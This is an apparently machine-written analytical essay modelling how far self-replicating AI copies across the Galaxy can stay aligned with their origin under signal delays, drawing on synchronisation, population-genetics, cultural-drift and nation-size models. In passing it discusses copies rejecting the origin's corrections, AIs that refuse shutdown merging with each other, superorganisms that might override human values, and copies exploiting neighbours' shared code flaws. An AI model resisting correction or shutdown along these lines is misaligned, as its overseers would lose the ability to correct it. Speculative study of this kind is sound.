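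### The drift that no correction can reach

Assume that the origin's values stay fixed, that the copy's values wander at random, and that only the origin can tell whether they have moved. Assume also that the copy accepts every correction. The limit then follows in five steps:

1. Without correction, the copy's average squared distance from the origin's values grows by σ² per unit of time.
2. A correction answers a report that is one round trip old. It can remove the deviation in the report, but not the drift of the last 2L/c.
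3. Even a perfect correction therefore leaves an average squared deviation of at least σ² × 2L/c.
4. The copy typically stays within the tolerance only if this is no more than δ².
5. Dividing by σ² and using T = δ²/σ² gives

L ≤ cT/2

The round trip must not take longer than the divergence time, T. With the drift rate and tolerance used earlier, T is 10,000 years and the limit is 5,000 light years. Even with perfect correction, a copy's values typically differ from the origin's by about 3 points at 500 light years, 10 points at 5,000 light years, and 32 points at 50,000 light years.

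The same limit applies to two copies that resynchronise by moving to the average of their values. Each message is only L/c old when it arrives, but both copies have drifted in that time, so the average squared difference is again σ² × 2L/c.

At the limit, about a third of the copies are outside the tolerance at any moment. To keep 95 per cent of them inside, the origin would have to hold the squared deviation to about a quarter of its value at the limit, which shortens the limit to roughly cT/8. Infrequent contact also shortens the limit, to c(T − P)/2 if the copy reports only once every P years. Reporting once a century therefore reduces it from 5,000 light years to 4,950.

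Steady drift gives the same formula. A copy whose values move in one direction at a rate r moves 2rL/c in a round trip, so the limit is cT/2 with T = δ/r. But an origin that has measured this rate can send the correction in advance, and then distance no longer matters. Rare, sudden changes don't fit the formula. If an argument shifts a copy's values by 20 points at once about every 10,000 years, a copy 500 light years away spends about a tenth of its time misaligned while it waits for corrections, and a copy 50 light years away spends about a hundredth.

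### Why a simple rule does worse

The limit assumes that the origin makes the best possible use of each report. A simpler rule is to have the copy move back at a rate proportional to the deviation it last reported. If x is the copy's deviation, τ is the round-trip delay and λ is the strength of the correction, then

rate of change of x = −λ × (x one round trip ago) + random pushes

Hunt, Szymanski and Korniss (2012), in *Network Coordination and Synchronization in a Noisy Environment with Time Delays*, study this equation as a model of flocks of birds, groups of vehicles and computer networks. They use an exact formula for the average squared deviation that Küchler and Mensch had found in 1992. In the notation used here, it is

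(σ²τ/2) × (1 + sin λτ)/(λτ cos λτ)

The second factor is smallest when λτ is about 0.739, where it equals 3.06. The deviation is then 1.53σ²τ, about 1.5 times the minimum of σ²τ that remains under perfect correction. Substituting τ = 2L/c and requiring the deviation to be at most δ² gives L ≤ cT/3.06, which is about a third of cT, compared with half of cT under perfect correction.

The rule also becomes dangerous if the origin corrects too strongly. The table gives the formula's results for a copy 1,000 light years away, with a round trip of 2,000 years and the drift rate used above. Even with perfect correction, this copy's values would typically be 4.5 points from the origin's.

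| Share of the reported deviation removed per century | Typical distance from the origin's values |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.8 points |
| 3.7% (the best choice) | 5.5 points |
| 7% | 9.1 points |
| 10% | grows without limit |

If the copy reports that it has moved from 50 to 60, the origin tells it to come down and repeats that instruction for 2,000 years, because the reports arriving in that time describe the copy as it was before any correction reached it. The copy overshoots, the origin then pushes it back up for too long, and if λτ is more than π/2 (about 1.57), each swing is larger than the last.

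An impatient origin can therefore do better by correcting less. Hunt and colleagues simulated a network of 100 nodes whose delay was 20 per cent too long for stable coordination. When the nodes adjusted to their neighbours only part of the time, the disagreement between them stopped growing. The origin could also record the corrections it had sent and allow for their effects. With a good enough record, it could reach the limit of cT/2.

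### How large the regions would be

Suppose a copy's values take 1,000 years of its own experience to drift by the tolerance. A copy that thinks faster gets through this experience sooner, so its region is smaller:

| Speed of thought | Divergence time | Limit with perfect correction | Limit with proportional correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,000 years | 500 light years | 327 light years |
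| 1,000 times human | 1 year | 0.5 light years | 0.33 light years |
| 1,000,000 times human | 9 hours | 32 times the Earth–Sun distance | 21 times the Earth–Sun distance |

The region of a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a human would reach slightly beyond the orbit of Neptune. Above about 120 times human speed, the region would not reach even the nearest star, 4.25 light years away. These figures would be too small if a copy's values changed mainly in response to slow events around it.

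In the first row, a region has a radius of 500 light years, so a galactic disc with a radius of 50,000 light years would hold about (50,000/500)², or 10,000, regions. If T halves, the radius halves and the number rises to 40,000. If the tolerance doubles instead, T and the radius quadruple and the number falls to 625.

This count treats the disc as flat, which is reasonable as long as the regions are about as wide as the disc is thick. If the disc is 1,000 light years thick and T is only 100 years, each region is a ball with a radius of 50 light years, and about 15 million of them would fit. Each further halving of T multiplies the number by eight.

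The count also requires only that each copy agree with the centre of its region. Copies on opposite edges drift independently, so they differ from each other more than either differs from the centre. If every pair in a region has to be within tolerance, the radius can be at most cT/4. In the first case, this gives a radius of 250 light years and about 40,000 regions.

Benford's guess that a prudent society would keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs fits these figures quite well. A radius of 300 parsecs, or nearly 1,000 light years, corresponds to a divergence time T of about 2,000 years. For a single region to cover the whole disc from its centre, T would have to be at least 100,000 years. But nobody has measured T, so we can't use the formula to predict which of these sizes to expect.

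### Corrections from next door

A copy could take corrections from its neighbours as well as from the origin. Its neighbours may be only ten light years away, and it could keep adjusting its values to the average of theirs. Whether this keeps values similar across a large region depends on how the stars are arranged.

*Coherence in Large-Scale Networks* (Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues, 2011) studies the same problem for vehicles that try to hold a formation while random forces push them. In a long single-file line, vehicles that watch only their neighbours can keep the right gap to the vehicle in front, but the whole line slowly stretches and contracts. Stronger local correction doesn't solve this in a long enough line, though it does work in three dimensions under certain conditions.

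The difference comes from the number of paths between two distant points. In a line of stars where neighbours typically differ by 1 point and the differences are independent, stars 100 steps apart differ by about 10 points, and stars 400 steps apart by about 20. In three dimensions, many chains of neighbours connect the same two stars, and their independent errors largely cancel out. The Galaxy's disc is an intermediate case because it is nearly flat over distances much greater than its thickness, and in a flat sheet the disagreement grows with size, but very slowly.

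So copies might stay in agreement over distances far beyond cT/2, even if no correction from the origin ever arrived in time. This serious exception to the limit has three conditions. The most basic is that neighbours must be close enough to correct each other in time. A 20-year round trip between neighbours is short enough at human speed, where T is 1,000 years, but far too long at 1,000 times human speed, where T is one year.

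Correction also requires the copies to drift independently, because neighbours can't correct a change they share. If shared influences cause a tenth of the variance, neighbours can remove most of the rest, and the shared part takes ten times as long to reach the tolerance as uncorrected drift would. The limit therefore rises from 500 light years to roughly 5,000.

Finally, the copies have to keep listening to each other however much they disagree, and their values have to be of a kind that can be averaged. The percentage of asteroids to use can be averaged, but a choice between two definitions of an observatory probably can't.

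Even if all of this holds, the copies agree only with each other, and their average may still drift away from the origin's values. If a million copies drift independently, their average would take a million times as long as a single copy to drift by the tolerance, or a billion years if T is 1,000 years.

Bamieh and colleagues distinguish relative feedback, in which a vehicle measures only its position relative to others, from absolute feedback, in which it also has its target position on a fixed grid. A copy would need a reliable record of the original values to use absolute feedback.

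### What genes show about neighbours

Local influence works differently for genes, because organisms inherit one variant or another and do not average them. Populations that are further apart tend to be less alike, which population geneticists call *isolation by distance*.

The standard model is the *stepping-stone model*, which Motoo Kimura proposed in 1953 and later worked out with George Weiss. It places colonies in a row. In every generation, a share m₁ of each colony's members moves to the colonies next door, and a much smaller share m∞ changes places with members drawn from the whole population. Mutation has the same mathematical effect as this long-range exchange, since both weaken the link between a colony and its neighbours. Owens (2015), in *Genetic Correlation in the One-Dimensional Stepping Stone Model of Population Structure*, gives Kimura and Weiss's result for the similarity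 of two colonies k steps apart:

r = e^(−k√(2m∞/m₁))

With Owens's example values of m₁ = 0.1 and m∞ = 0.00004, the similarity between colonies falls to 37 per cent at a distance of about 35 colonies and to 6 per cent at 100. If m∞ stands for mutation, the distance over which colonies resemble each other is proportional to 1/√(mutation rate), so making mutations four times as common halves it.

According to *Pair coalescence times of ancestral lineages of two-dimensional logistic branching random walks* (2024), the French mathematician Gustave Malécot had already derived a similar rule in the 1940s for populations spread continuously over two dimensions. In his formula, the relevant length is the typical distance between parent and offspring divided by √(2 × mutation rate). For a continuous line, *Genetic Demixing and Evolutionary Forces in the One-Dimensional Stepping Stone Model* (2009)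 gives the length as √(D/μ), where D measures how quickly organisms disperse and μ is the total mutation rate.

The square root appears because a gene that passes from neighbour to neighbour moves back and forth at random. Like a copy's drifting values, it gets only twice as far in four times the time. A variant lasts about 1/μ generations before it mutates, so it spreads over a distance proportional to √(1/μ). A radio signal, by contrast, travels in a straight line and covers a distance proportional to time.

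Copies could stay similar over a much greater distance if the origin corrected them directly than if systems only exchanged machines with their neighbours. Suppose the stars stand in a row ten light years apart. Each century, half of each system's machines come from the two neighbouring systems, and one machine in a hundred switches to new values at random, so a machine keeps its values for 10,000 years on average. Kimura and Weiss's formula then gives a distance of five systems, or 50 light years, over which similarity falls to 37 per cent. If the origin could correct copies directly by signal, the same divergence time would give a limit of 5,000 light years. If values lasted four times as long, the distance under neighbour exchange would double to 100 light years, and the limit under direct correction would rise to 20,000.

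Kimura and Weiss had assumed an infinite row of colonies, so Owens also tested the formula on finite rows. In a simulation with 1,000 colonies, the similarity of colonies five steps apart took about 15,000 generations to settle. At a century per generation, that is 1.5 million years, so a young expansion would not show this pattern yet. The results also differed substantially from the formula when members moved many colonies at a time.

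### Axelrod's model of culture

Copies might also pass on values the way people pass on customs. In 1997, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a model in which each agent on a grid has one of several possible traits for each cultural feature, such as language or dress. At every step, two neighbours chosen at random interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they agree. If they interact, one adopts a trait from the other. Neighbours that have nothing in common never interact, so the grid may end up with a single culture or with a patchwork of cultures that no longer influence each other.

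In *Global culture*, Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues added noise by occasionally changing a trait at random. A very small amount of noise made a grid of 2,500 agents, each with ten features, more uniform, because a random change occasionally gives two neighbouring cultures a trait in common, and they can then influence each other again. Too much noise breaks up even a uniform grid.

A random change in a uniform grid of N agents takes on average about N ln N steps to die out or spread to everyone. If the next change usually arrives later than that, the grid has time to become uniform again, but if changes arrive sooner, they accumulate. The grid therefore stays uniform only if the chance of a random change per step is below roughly 1/(N ln N). This threshold is about one in 20,000 for 2,500 agents and one in 92,000 for 10,000, so larger systems break up at lower levels of noise.

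If 10,000 colonies each compared themselves with a neighbour once a century, they would stay uniform only if each colony changed a trait on its own no more than about once in nine million years. The number of colonies on a flat grid is proportional to its area, so the greatest radius of a uniform system is proportional to the square root of the time between a colony's independent changes, apart from the slowly changing logarithm, as in the genetic models.

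According to *Binary and Multivariate Stochastic Models of Consensus Formation*, many cultures persist at any level of noise in the limit of very large systems. But *Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation* points out that a finite system always has a definite threshold, which would not appear in a calculation for an infinite one. A galaxy is finite, so copies whose values drift slowly enough could remain uniform throughout it.

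Uniform copies could still lose the origin's values. Klemm and colleagues found that, over long periods, a uniform grid moves from one shared culture to another as a random change occasionally spreads to everyone. They also found that the largest cultural area responded to noise in the same way when agents could copy any neighbour, so this response doesn't depend on Axelrod's assumption that agents prefer to copy those who resemble them.

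Campos, Reia and Fontanari (2025), in *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model*, come closer to the idea of tolerance. Their agents have two traits, each a number between 0 and 1, and treat traits as the same if they differ by no more than a threshold d. When agents started with random values and copied perfectly, the grid broke into many small domains if d was below about 0.078, and formed a few very large ones if d was above that. This critical value is about 8 points on the 0 to 100 scale used for asteroids. When copying was slightly inaccurate, large grids never settled. Campos and colleagues conclude that true convergence is very unlikely in large societies that keep changing.

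That conclusion applies less directly to an origin's copies, which start out identical. In this model, an agent changes a trait only when it differs from a neighbour's by more than d, so a grid of identical agents would never change. The model therefore doesn't show how quickly copies diverge, only how hard it is to make different agents more alike.

Campos and colleagues also define a domain, a looser grouping than the region defined earlier. They link neighbours that are similar enough and count everyone connected by such links as one domain, so members far apart can differ by more than d. One domain could therefore stretch across the Galaxy while the copies at its two ends counted each other as misaligned.

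### Sectors in growing colonies

Nearby copies might agree because they influence each other. In an expansion, they may also agree because they share a recent ancestor. Experiments with microbes show that shared ancestry alone can divide territory into large, distinct areas.

In *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2008) mixed two strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that were genetically identical except for a fluorescent marker that made each glow in a different colour. They put a drop with about a million cells on a plate of nutrient gel and watched it grow for four days. The centre remained a fine mixture of both colours, but further out the colony separated into single-coloured sectors, like slices of a pie. They tested cells from the sectors and found that neither strain grew significantly faster than the other.

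The sectors arose by chance. Only cells within about 0.07 millimetres of the edge could pass on their genes to new growth. When one colour happened to disappear from a short stretch of the edge, all later growth from that stretch had the other colour. The pattern behind the edge hardly changed.

The borders between sectors wandered as the colony grew. Where two borders met, the sector between them lost its place at the edge and stopped growing. But the growing edge also moved the remaining borders apart, eventually faster than they could wander together. From then on, the number of sectors stayed the same while each grew wider. Hallatschek and colleagues estimated that this number rises with about the 0.35th power of the radius of the original drop, so a drop twice as wide would leave only about 27 per cent more sectors. Yeast colonies formed more sectors, with straighter borders.

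An expansion among the stars could divide in a similar way if the copies held different values when they set out or soon afterwards. All the copies on one side of the expansion might then descend from a single early copy and share its values. Unlike a region that depends on round-trip signals, such a sector has no maximum size, and it grows as long as the expansion does.

But the bacteria's colours did not change as they spread. If values drift in every line of descent, two copies at opposite ends of a sector have had a long time to diverge and may disagree despite their common ancestor. If values take 1,000 years to diverge, an expansion at a tenth of the speed of light covers only 100 light years in that time. Sectors would therefore remain uniform over long distances only if values changed very slowly or if copies corrected one another.

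It is also uncertain how well the pattern carries over to three dimensions. *A Quantitative Test of Population Genetics Using Spatio-Genetic Patterns in Bacterial Colonies* (2011) tested the theory of expanding populations using sectors in colonies of two bacterial species, but these colonies also grew on a surface. In *Genetic mixing and demixing on expanding spherical frontiers*, García Vázquez, Mitarai and Jauffred (2024) grew *E. coli* inside a gel, where it could spread in every direction. They note that such experiments have been rare.

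None of these researchers wrote about agents that copy themselves, but the geometry of the problem carries over. Changes arise locally and at random. They spread slowly where influence passes only between neighbours, and only along lines of descent where it passes only from parent to offspring. The weakest assumption is that copies can be influenced only in these ways. Unlike bacteria, a copy can listen to signals from home or from any other star. It might also reject a change in values, whereas bacteria pass on their mutations. On the other hand, the models of genes and culture ignore the time a message takes to arrive, which hardly matters for slow minds at neighbouring stars but is a serious omission for fast ones.

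### When distance stops mattering

The limit of cT/2 disappears if each copy has a trustworthy archive of the original values and returns to them. The copy can then find and correct its own deviation without waiting for a signal, so its distance from home doesn't matter.

A weak pull from the archive is enough. As with the restoring pull described earlier, the average squared deviation settles at σ²/2κ, which is within δ² as long as κ is at least 1/(2T). If the divergence time is 1,000 years, the archive needs to remove only 5 per cent of the deviation per century. If it removed 20 per cent per century, the copy would typically stay within half the tolerance.

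A copy can't rely on even a perfectly preserved archive if its understanding of the archive drifts. Suppose a regular check removes all drift except that caused by misreadings, which account for a hundredth of the original drift variance. The remaining drift has a divergence time of 100,000 years instead of 1,000. If only the origin can detect the misreadings, distance matters again, but the limit is now 50,000 light years.

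Hunt and colleagues found that self-knowledge also removes the danger of overcorrection. In a fully connected network where every node knows its own state without delay and only reports from the others arrive late, the disagreement stays finite however strong the correction is. Under the proportional rule, the swings grow because the copy acts on an old report about itself.

An archive helps little if the origin's own values change. After a time T, the origin's values have typically drifted from the archived ones by the tolerance, so even a copy right next to the origin would be misaligned with it if the copy kept the archived values.

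The origin can instead broadcast its current values, and the copies can adopt each broadcast when it arrives. If the copies add no drift of their own, they differ from the origin only by how much its values changed during the signal's travel time, L/c. Keeping σ²L/c within δ² gives L ≤ cT, twice the earlier limit, because the relevant drift now occurs during one journey instead of two. If T is 1,000 years, copies up to 1,000 light years away would typically remain aligned with the origin.

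If copies follow such a broadcast, the regions of agreement would be shells around the origin, each about cT thick. Two copies on opposite sides of the origin, each 10,000 light years from it, receive the same values on the same day and agree exactly. A copy 10,000 light years away and another 12,000 light years away in the same direction are much closer together, but the second holds values that are 2,000 years older, so at this drift rate they are typically misaligned.

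If nothing corrects the copies, independent copies typically become misaligned after T/2, or 500 years in this case, even at neighbouring stars. Shared experiences may delay this, but if the copies' values drift independently, even slightly, they will eventually differ by more than any fixed tolerance. Each region then shrinks to a single planetary system, or to a single machine if the machines within the system don't compare their values either.

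## Whether diverged copies form separate territories

Copies whose values have moved apart do not automatically divide space between them. They might go on sharing the same systems, agree on a common policy, or fight until one of them rules everything. Each controls its own region only if three things are true:

1. The difference matters, because the copies want incompatible things from the same matter.
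2. They can't settle it with a bargain that both prefer to separate control.
3. Neither can conquer the other.

### When a difference needs a border

Some differences in values would not require a border between copies. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* calls two sets of aims resource-compatible if the same resources can largely satisfy both. For example, a copy that wants asteroids for telescopes could share a system with one that wants a giant planet's gas for fuel. Some agents may also be easy to satisfy. An agent that wants a pleasant Milky Way and cares little about the rest of the universe would not compete for a distant galaxy with a neighbour that wants as much space as possible.

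Even incompatible aims may favour a shared policy over a border. Suppose one copy thinks it right to use 40 per cent of the loose material and its neighbour thinks 60, and that they have two systems to govern. They can take one system each, or use 50 per cent in both. Suppose also that a system run 20 points away from a copy's own figure costs that copy 1 unit. The loss to each copy then depends on what it cares about and on how the loss grows:

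| What each copy cares about | Loss with one system each | Loss with 50 per cent in both |
|---|---|---|
| Its own system, loss grows with the square of the distance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both systems, loss grows with the square of the distance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both systems, loss grows in proportion to the distance | 1 | 1 |
| Both systems, any difference loses everything | 1 | 2 |

A border suits copies that care only about their own systems. It also suits copies with fragile values, since a compromise between two definitions of an observatory may produce something that neither copy counts as an observatory. But copies that care about every system, and mind large departures from what they want much more than small ones, lose half as much under a common policy as under a border. This probably applies to the AI in the running example, which wants half of every system spared.

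### Torres and Ćirković on war among the stars

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, argued in 2018 that colonies in space would diverge and fight. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), by the philosopher John Danaher, sets out the argument. Torres starts from Thomas Hobbes's claim that people without a government attack each other to get scarce goods, protect themselves and gain a reputation. Hobbes thought only a power strong enough to keep order, which he called Leviathan, could stop the attacks.

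Torres gives three reasons why nobody could build a Leviathan, a central government able to keep the peace, over space colonies. Isolated colonies would become different species, with different emotions and ways of understanding the world. The distances between them would rule out common institutions and make communication unreliable. New weapons could have such range and destructive power that the threat of retaliation would no longer deter anyone. Some scholars think that democracy or trade keeps the peace between states on Earth without a world government, but Torres answers that colonies might have neither.

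Danaher points out that, on the most careful reading, this shows only that we can't rule out a catastrophic war. He thinks isolation makes such a war less likely, because Hobbes's trap requires scarce goods that both sides want and a neighbour close enough to take them. Danaher sees little reason to worry about what a colony 200 light years away is doing.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković goes further in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that aggression, territoriality and favouring one's kin are products of natural selection, and that minds that no longer reproduce biologically would lose them. He says anyone who expects war from other causes has to show that those causes would produce it. He also objects to the idea of weapons that could destroy a galaxy, because pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years and about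 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy.

Communication delays matter too, but Ćirković thinks Torres treats them all alike. Delays of minutes or hours within the solar system are trivial, and delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires. Only delays of thousands of years or more would have some of the effects that Torres describes. But this depends on the speed of thought, because even an hour is a long delay for a very fast mind.

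The argument about aggression applies fairly well to an origin's copies, since nobody bred them to fight. But a copy could still attack out of fear, which doesn't require an evolved instinct. Suppose a copy at 50 sees its neighbour move from 50 to 65, and expects it to reach 90 and then try to impose that figure elsewhere. The copy has a reason to attack while the two are still equally strong, even if it dislikes fighting. So the chance of war depends more on whether an attack could succeed than on the copies' temperament.

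### What makes a star system hard to take

*Defence dominance* means that holding territory requires far fewer resources than capturing it. Ćirković thinks the difference is orders of magnitude in conflicts between stars, because defenders can see more, supply themselves more easily and concentrate their forces. They could also destroy everything in a system except the star before giving it up. Even if colonists had taken 99 per cent of the Galaxy's stars, billions would remain undefended, and an attacker looking for matter would do better to settle one of those.

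By a rough calculation, the defender could have a large advantage. A 1,000-tonne ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, roughly three quarters of the energy humanity uses in a year. The ship has to shed all of this energy to stop, which would be difficult to hide. It then has 1,000 tonnes of equipment to fight the industry of a whole planetary system.

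The defender may also have a long time to prepare. If the ship sets out from 100 light years away, it takes 1,000 years to arrive, but light from its launch takes only 100. A defender that noticed the launch would have 900 years' warning. The attackers' technological lead would therefore have to be very large to last the trip, unless they could keep improving their weapons on the way.

Several things could overturn this advantage:

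- **Much faster ships.** At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the same attack would arrive only about a year after the light from its launch.
- **A very large technological lead.** Ćirković accepts this exception but thinks it unlikely between two factions descended from humans. It might be likelier between copies that think at very different speeds.
- **An aim to destroy rather than capture.** A missile doesn't have to stop. One kilogram at a tenth of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 100,000 tonnes of TNT, and the attacker could settle the ruined system later.
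- **An attack by signal.** Ćirković expects anyone who wants to spread an ideology to send messages or self-reproducing software instead of an army. He also expects defences against these to improve, as they have against computer viruses. But copies have an unusual weakness here, because each can study its own program to find flaws that its neighbours still share.
- **A large alliance.** If a system could bring only 1 per cent of its strength to bear on a neighbour, it would lose to an equal. But more than a hundred allied systems could overwhelm one that stood alone.

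Ćirković's argument about undefended stars also applies only to attackers that want more matter. A copy that can't tolerate what a neighbour does with the neighbour's own comets gains nothing from an empty star elsewhere. Still, a single system could probably hold out against another of similar strength unless attackers are very fast or far ahead, though small regions would be less secure next to a large bloc.

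### Bargains between copies that can predict each other

Copies that can't defeat each other may still do better by cooperating. Suppose two copies can exchange discoveries by radio, and each loses 1 unit of value a year by sending and gains 2 by receiving. If both send, each has a net gain of 1. But whatever the other does, a copy is better off by 1 if it doesn't send, so two copies that reason this way send nothing and gain nothing.

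Similar copies might still share. According to some decision theorists, an agent facing a sufficiently similar opponent should cooperate, because the opponent is then more likely to cooperate too. If the copies choose alike with probability q, sharing has an expected value of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, and withholding has an expected value of 2(1 − q). Sharing is better if q is above 75 per cent. Critics reply that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so a copy shouldn't count the match as a benefit of sharing.

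Oesterheld, who applies the idea to civilisations elsewhere in the universe, argues that collaborators gain the most if they all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of everyone's goals. In the example of the two systems, with equal weights and losses that grow with the square of the distance, that means using 50 per cent in both. Value drift need not prevent such a bargain. The copies have to choose in the same way, which they might still do after their goals diverge. But learning could also change how they choose.

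A participant in the discussion *why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* doubts that cooperation is trivial "even with a near-copy of yourself". The red and green button game described earlier supports this doubt, because two identical agents can both expect the worse choice and make it.

### Merging instead of trading

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested a more thorough solution in *trade or merge?* (2008), which compares two AIs to two companies that can either trade or merge. Trade involves continual bargaining and enforcement. A merger avoids some of this, but merged companies still have to supervise employees who have their own aims. AIs could avoid this supervision too, by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their goals, checking it during construction, and handing over everything they own to it. Dai thinks it is much easier to check a new AI as it is built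 than to prove what program an existing one is running.

If merging takes so few resources, a society of AIs might voluntarily combine into a single AI. Minds that can't merge could instead modify themselves to share a combined goal, if a trusted third party verified the changes. That process might stop with two groups left, because no third party would remain to check them.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai also concludes that AIs that can merge would not need laws to keep peace among themselves, and that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could apparently not merge with one that doesn't. Similarly, a copy that has to accept the origin's corrections couldn't safely merge with a neighbour that rejects them, so an origin that keeps its copies correctable may make it harder for them to settle their differences.

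Some mergers fail even between willing partners. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gives two examples. In one, an AI wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples, and neither gets anything from less. A merged AI that maximised the sum of their goals would pursue whichever was slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the less likely goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept an even chance of each outcome, but an ordinary maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of its two options. They could perhaps toss the coin first and build an AI bound by the result.

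In the other example, two AIs find a safe whose contents are worth 3 units to each. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which would be worth 2 units if put to its best other use. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 units from trying its own. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 units, and leave the safe shut, so the two would rather stay separate. Such disagreement should be less of a problem for copies that began with the same beliefs and can exchange all their evidence, unless they have come to weigh evidence differently.

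Dai's proposal assumes that an AI's goals can be stated and averaged, but real systems might hold them in a form that is hard to extract. In the discussion of whether AIs would coordinate well, Dai replies that such AIs could still negotiate and jointly build a successor with compromise values. That seems right for copies in the same place, but negotiating and building together seems harder for copies at different stars.

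### Why distance makes agreements hard to keep

A copy can send its neighbour a complete program and claim to be running it, but the neighbour can't verify the claim by radio. Telescopes show only the past, and only what the other copy leaves visible. To merge properly, the two would have to build their successor together and install it in both systems, so at least one would have to let in machines it could not fully inspect from home.

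Retaliation is also slow. In the radio trade, a copy that stops sending keeps receiving for a full round trip, because its neighbour has to notice and the neighbour's last messages have to arrive. The copy saves 1 unit a year until then and loses 1 unit a year afterwards. If it halves the weight it gives to gains and losses for every H years they lie in the future, it benefits from cheating when the round trip is longer than H. With an H of 1,000 years, the threat of retaliation deters cheating between copies up to 500 light years apart.

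A copy that doesn't discount the future would never gain by cheating in this example. But a copy that expects its successors to want different things has less reason to protect what they will earn. Value drift can therefore make copies less patient as well as causing them to disagree. Threats to end a trade also don't deter a one-time act such as dismantling a moon. Copies might solve part of the problem by installing local guardians in advance to enforce contracts.

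### Superorganisms

Copies may need fewer contracts if they care more about their shared aims than about themselves. Carl Shulman argued in a 2010 paper on whole brain emulation that competition would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. For example, an emulation might agree to be deleted after finishing a job because its siblings would carry on the same work. He thought such groups could become capable enough to override human values, but might also help solve global coordination problems.

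Robin Hanson doubts that large systems would have such unity, because when their parts adapt to different local circumstances, the parts' values may evolve independently too. One reply is that light is fast and sending information takes few resources, so builders would design the parts to keep communicating. Settled systems could do research and send the results to the frontier, which would send back its findings. The whole could also tolerate a few rebels as long as they were weak.

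The reply works well only for copies whose round-trip delay is short compared with the time their values take to diverge. Shulman's mechanism also requires the copies to keep the aims for which they would sacrifice themselves. A superorganism seems quite plausible around one star, but spreading over many stars would weaken the agreement that holds it together.

### How large a jurisdiction should be

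Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore's *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997) presents an economic model of how large a territory one government should cover. A larger country spreads the cost of defence, courts and other public goods over more taxpayers, but its people differ more in what they want, and they all have to live under the same policies.

In the version given by Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, people live evenly spread along a line, and those who live further apart have more different preferences. Let S be the size of a country, G the fixed cost of its government, and h the loss a person suffers for each unit of distance from the government. Each person's share of the fixed cost is G/S. The government sits in the middle, so people are on average S/4 away from it and lose hS/4. If trade across borders is completely free,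 the best size is the one that minimises

G/S + hS/4

Setting the derivative to zero gives h/4 = G/S², and so

S* = 2√(G/h)

If preferences differ four times as much with distance, the best size halves.

With trade barriers, a larger country has the further benefit of a larger home market. Alesina and colleagues measure openness by ω, which runs from 0 for no foreign trade to 1 for completely free trade. If M is what each location would produce under free trade, their formula can be written as

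S* = √(4G/(h − 4(1 − ω)M))

Barriers therefore make the best country larger, and if h is no more than 4(1 − ω)M, a single country covering everything is best. Copies would trade very little metal between stars, but they could exchange designs by radio. If they did so freely across borders, they would lose one reason to form large regions.

The drift figures from earlier sections can also be used in the model. Suppose systems lie in a row ten light years apart, with a government in the middle whose values stay fixed. If the government corrects the other systems as well as delay allows, the average squared distance between their values and its own is σ² × 2L/c. If loss grows with the square of that distance, the average loss is proportional to L, as the model requires.

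With a drift rate of 1 squared point per century, and with 50 points losing everything, a system 500 light years away loses 0.4 per cent of its value on average. That makes h 0.008 per cent for each step of ten light years. If the shared government costs 20 per cent of one system's output, then

S* = 2√(0.2/0.00008) = 100 systems

The best length for a region is 1,000 light years. Each system gives up 0.2 per cent of its output and loses another 0.2 per cent on average because the common policy doesn't quite suit it.

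If values drift four times as fast, the best region shrinks to 50 systems, or 500 light years. The furthest distance at which correction works falls more steeply, from 5,000 light years to 1,250, because it is proportional to the divergence time, while the best size is proportional to its square root. In both cases, the copies would choose regions much smaller than delay allows. They would choose larger ones if the government provided something that took more resources, such as defence against a large neighbour.

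### Why the best size may not be the actual size

Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, add the risk of conflict and let people vote on borders. In the notation used here, the number of countries is

N = √((h − pe)/2G)

where p is the chance that a dealing between people from different countries turns into a conflict, and e is each person's share of the resources at stake. Conflict makes countries larger, both because larger ones spend less per person on defence and because their people deal with fewer foreigners. If pe rises from zero to three quarters of h, the number of countries halves. Defence dominance would probably have the opposite effect, since copies that could hold their systems cheaply would have less reason to join a large bloc.

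With no conflict, this formula gives about 41 per cent more countries than the best number. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) explains why with three equally large regions. For illustration, suppose government costs each person 3 units in an independent region but only 1 in a union. The union adopts the policy that suits the central region, which leaves each person in the two outer regions 2.5 units worse off. They save only 2 units on government, so they vote to leave. But for every three people, one from each region, the union saves 6 units on government and the losses from unwanted policy total only 5, so breaking it up leaves the three regions worse off overall.

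The centre could promise to pay the outer regions to stay. But Spolaore points out that they may not believe the promise, because taxes are easier to change than borders. Copies might make such a promise credible by writing it into a successor they build together, if they could verify what each system was running.

The prediction of too many countries depends heavily on the assumption that people are evenly spread, according to *The number and size of nations revisited* (Radax, 2009). According to a review of Alesina and Spolaore's later book for the Independent Institute, the prediction can also reverse if the loss from distance rises faster than distance itself. It may not hold for diverged copies, because stars in a galaxy are unevenly spread and copies need not vote. The trade-off between shared costs and differing preferences is more general than these predictions about borders.

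### Many regions, a federation or one bloc

Copies are likely to form many sovereign regions if defence takes few resources and the copies either care mostly about their own systems or can't accept a compromise. They are also likely to do so if signals take so long that nobody can verify a bargain or punish a breach in time. These regions might never fight, but they would stay separate because they would have little to gain from a common government.

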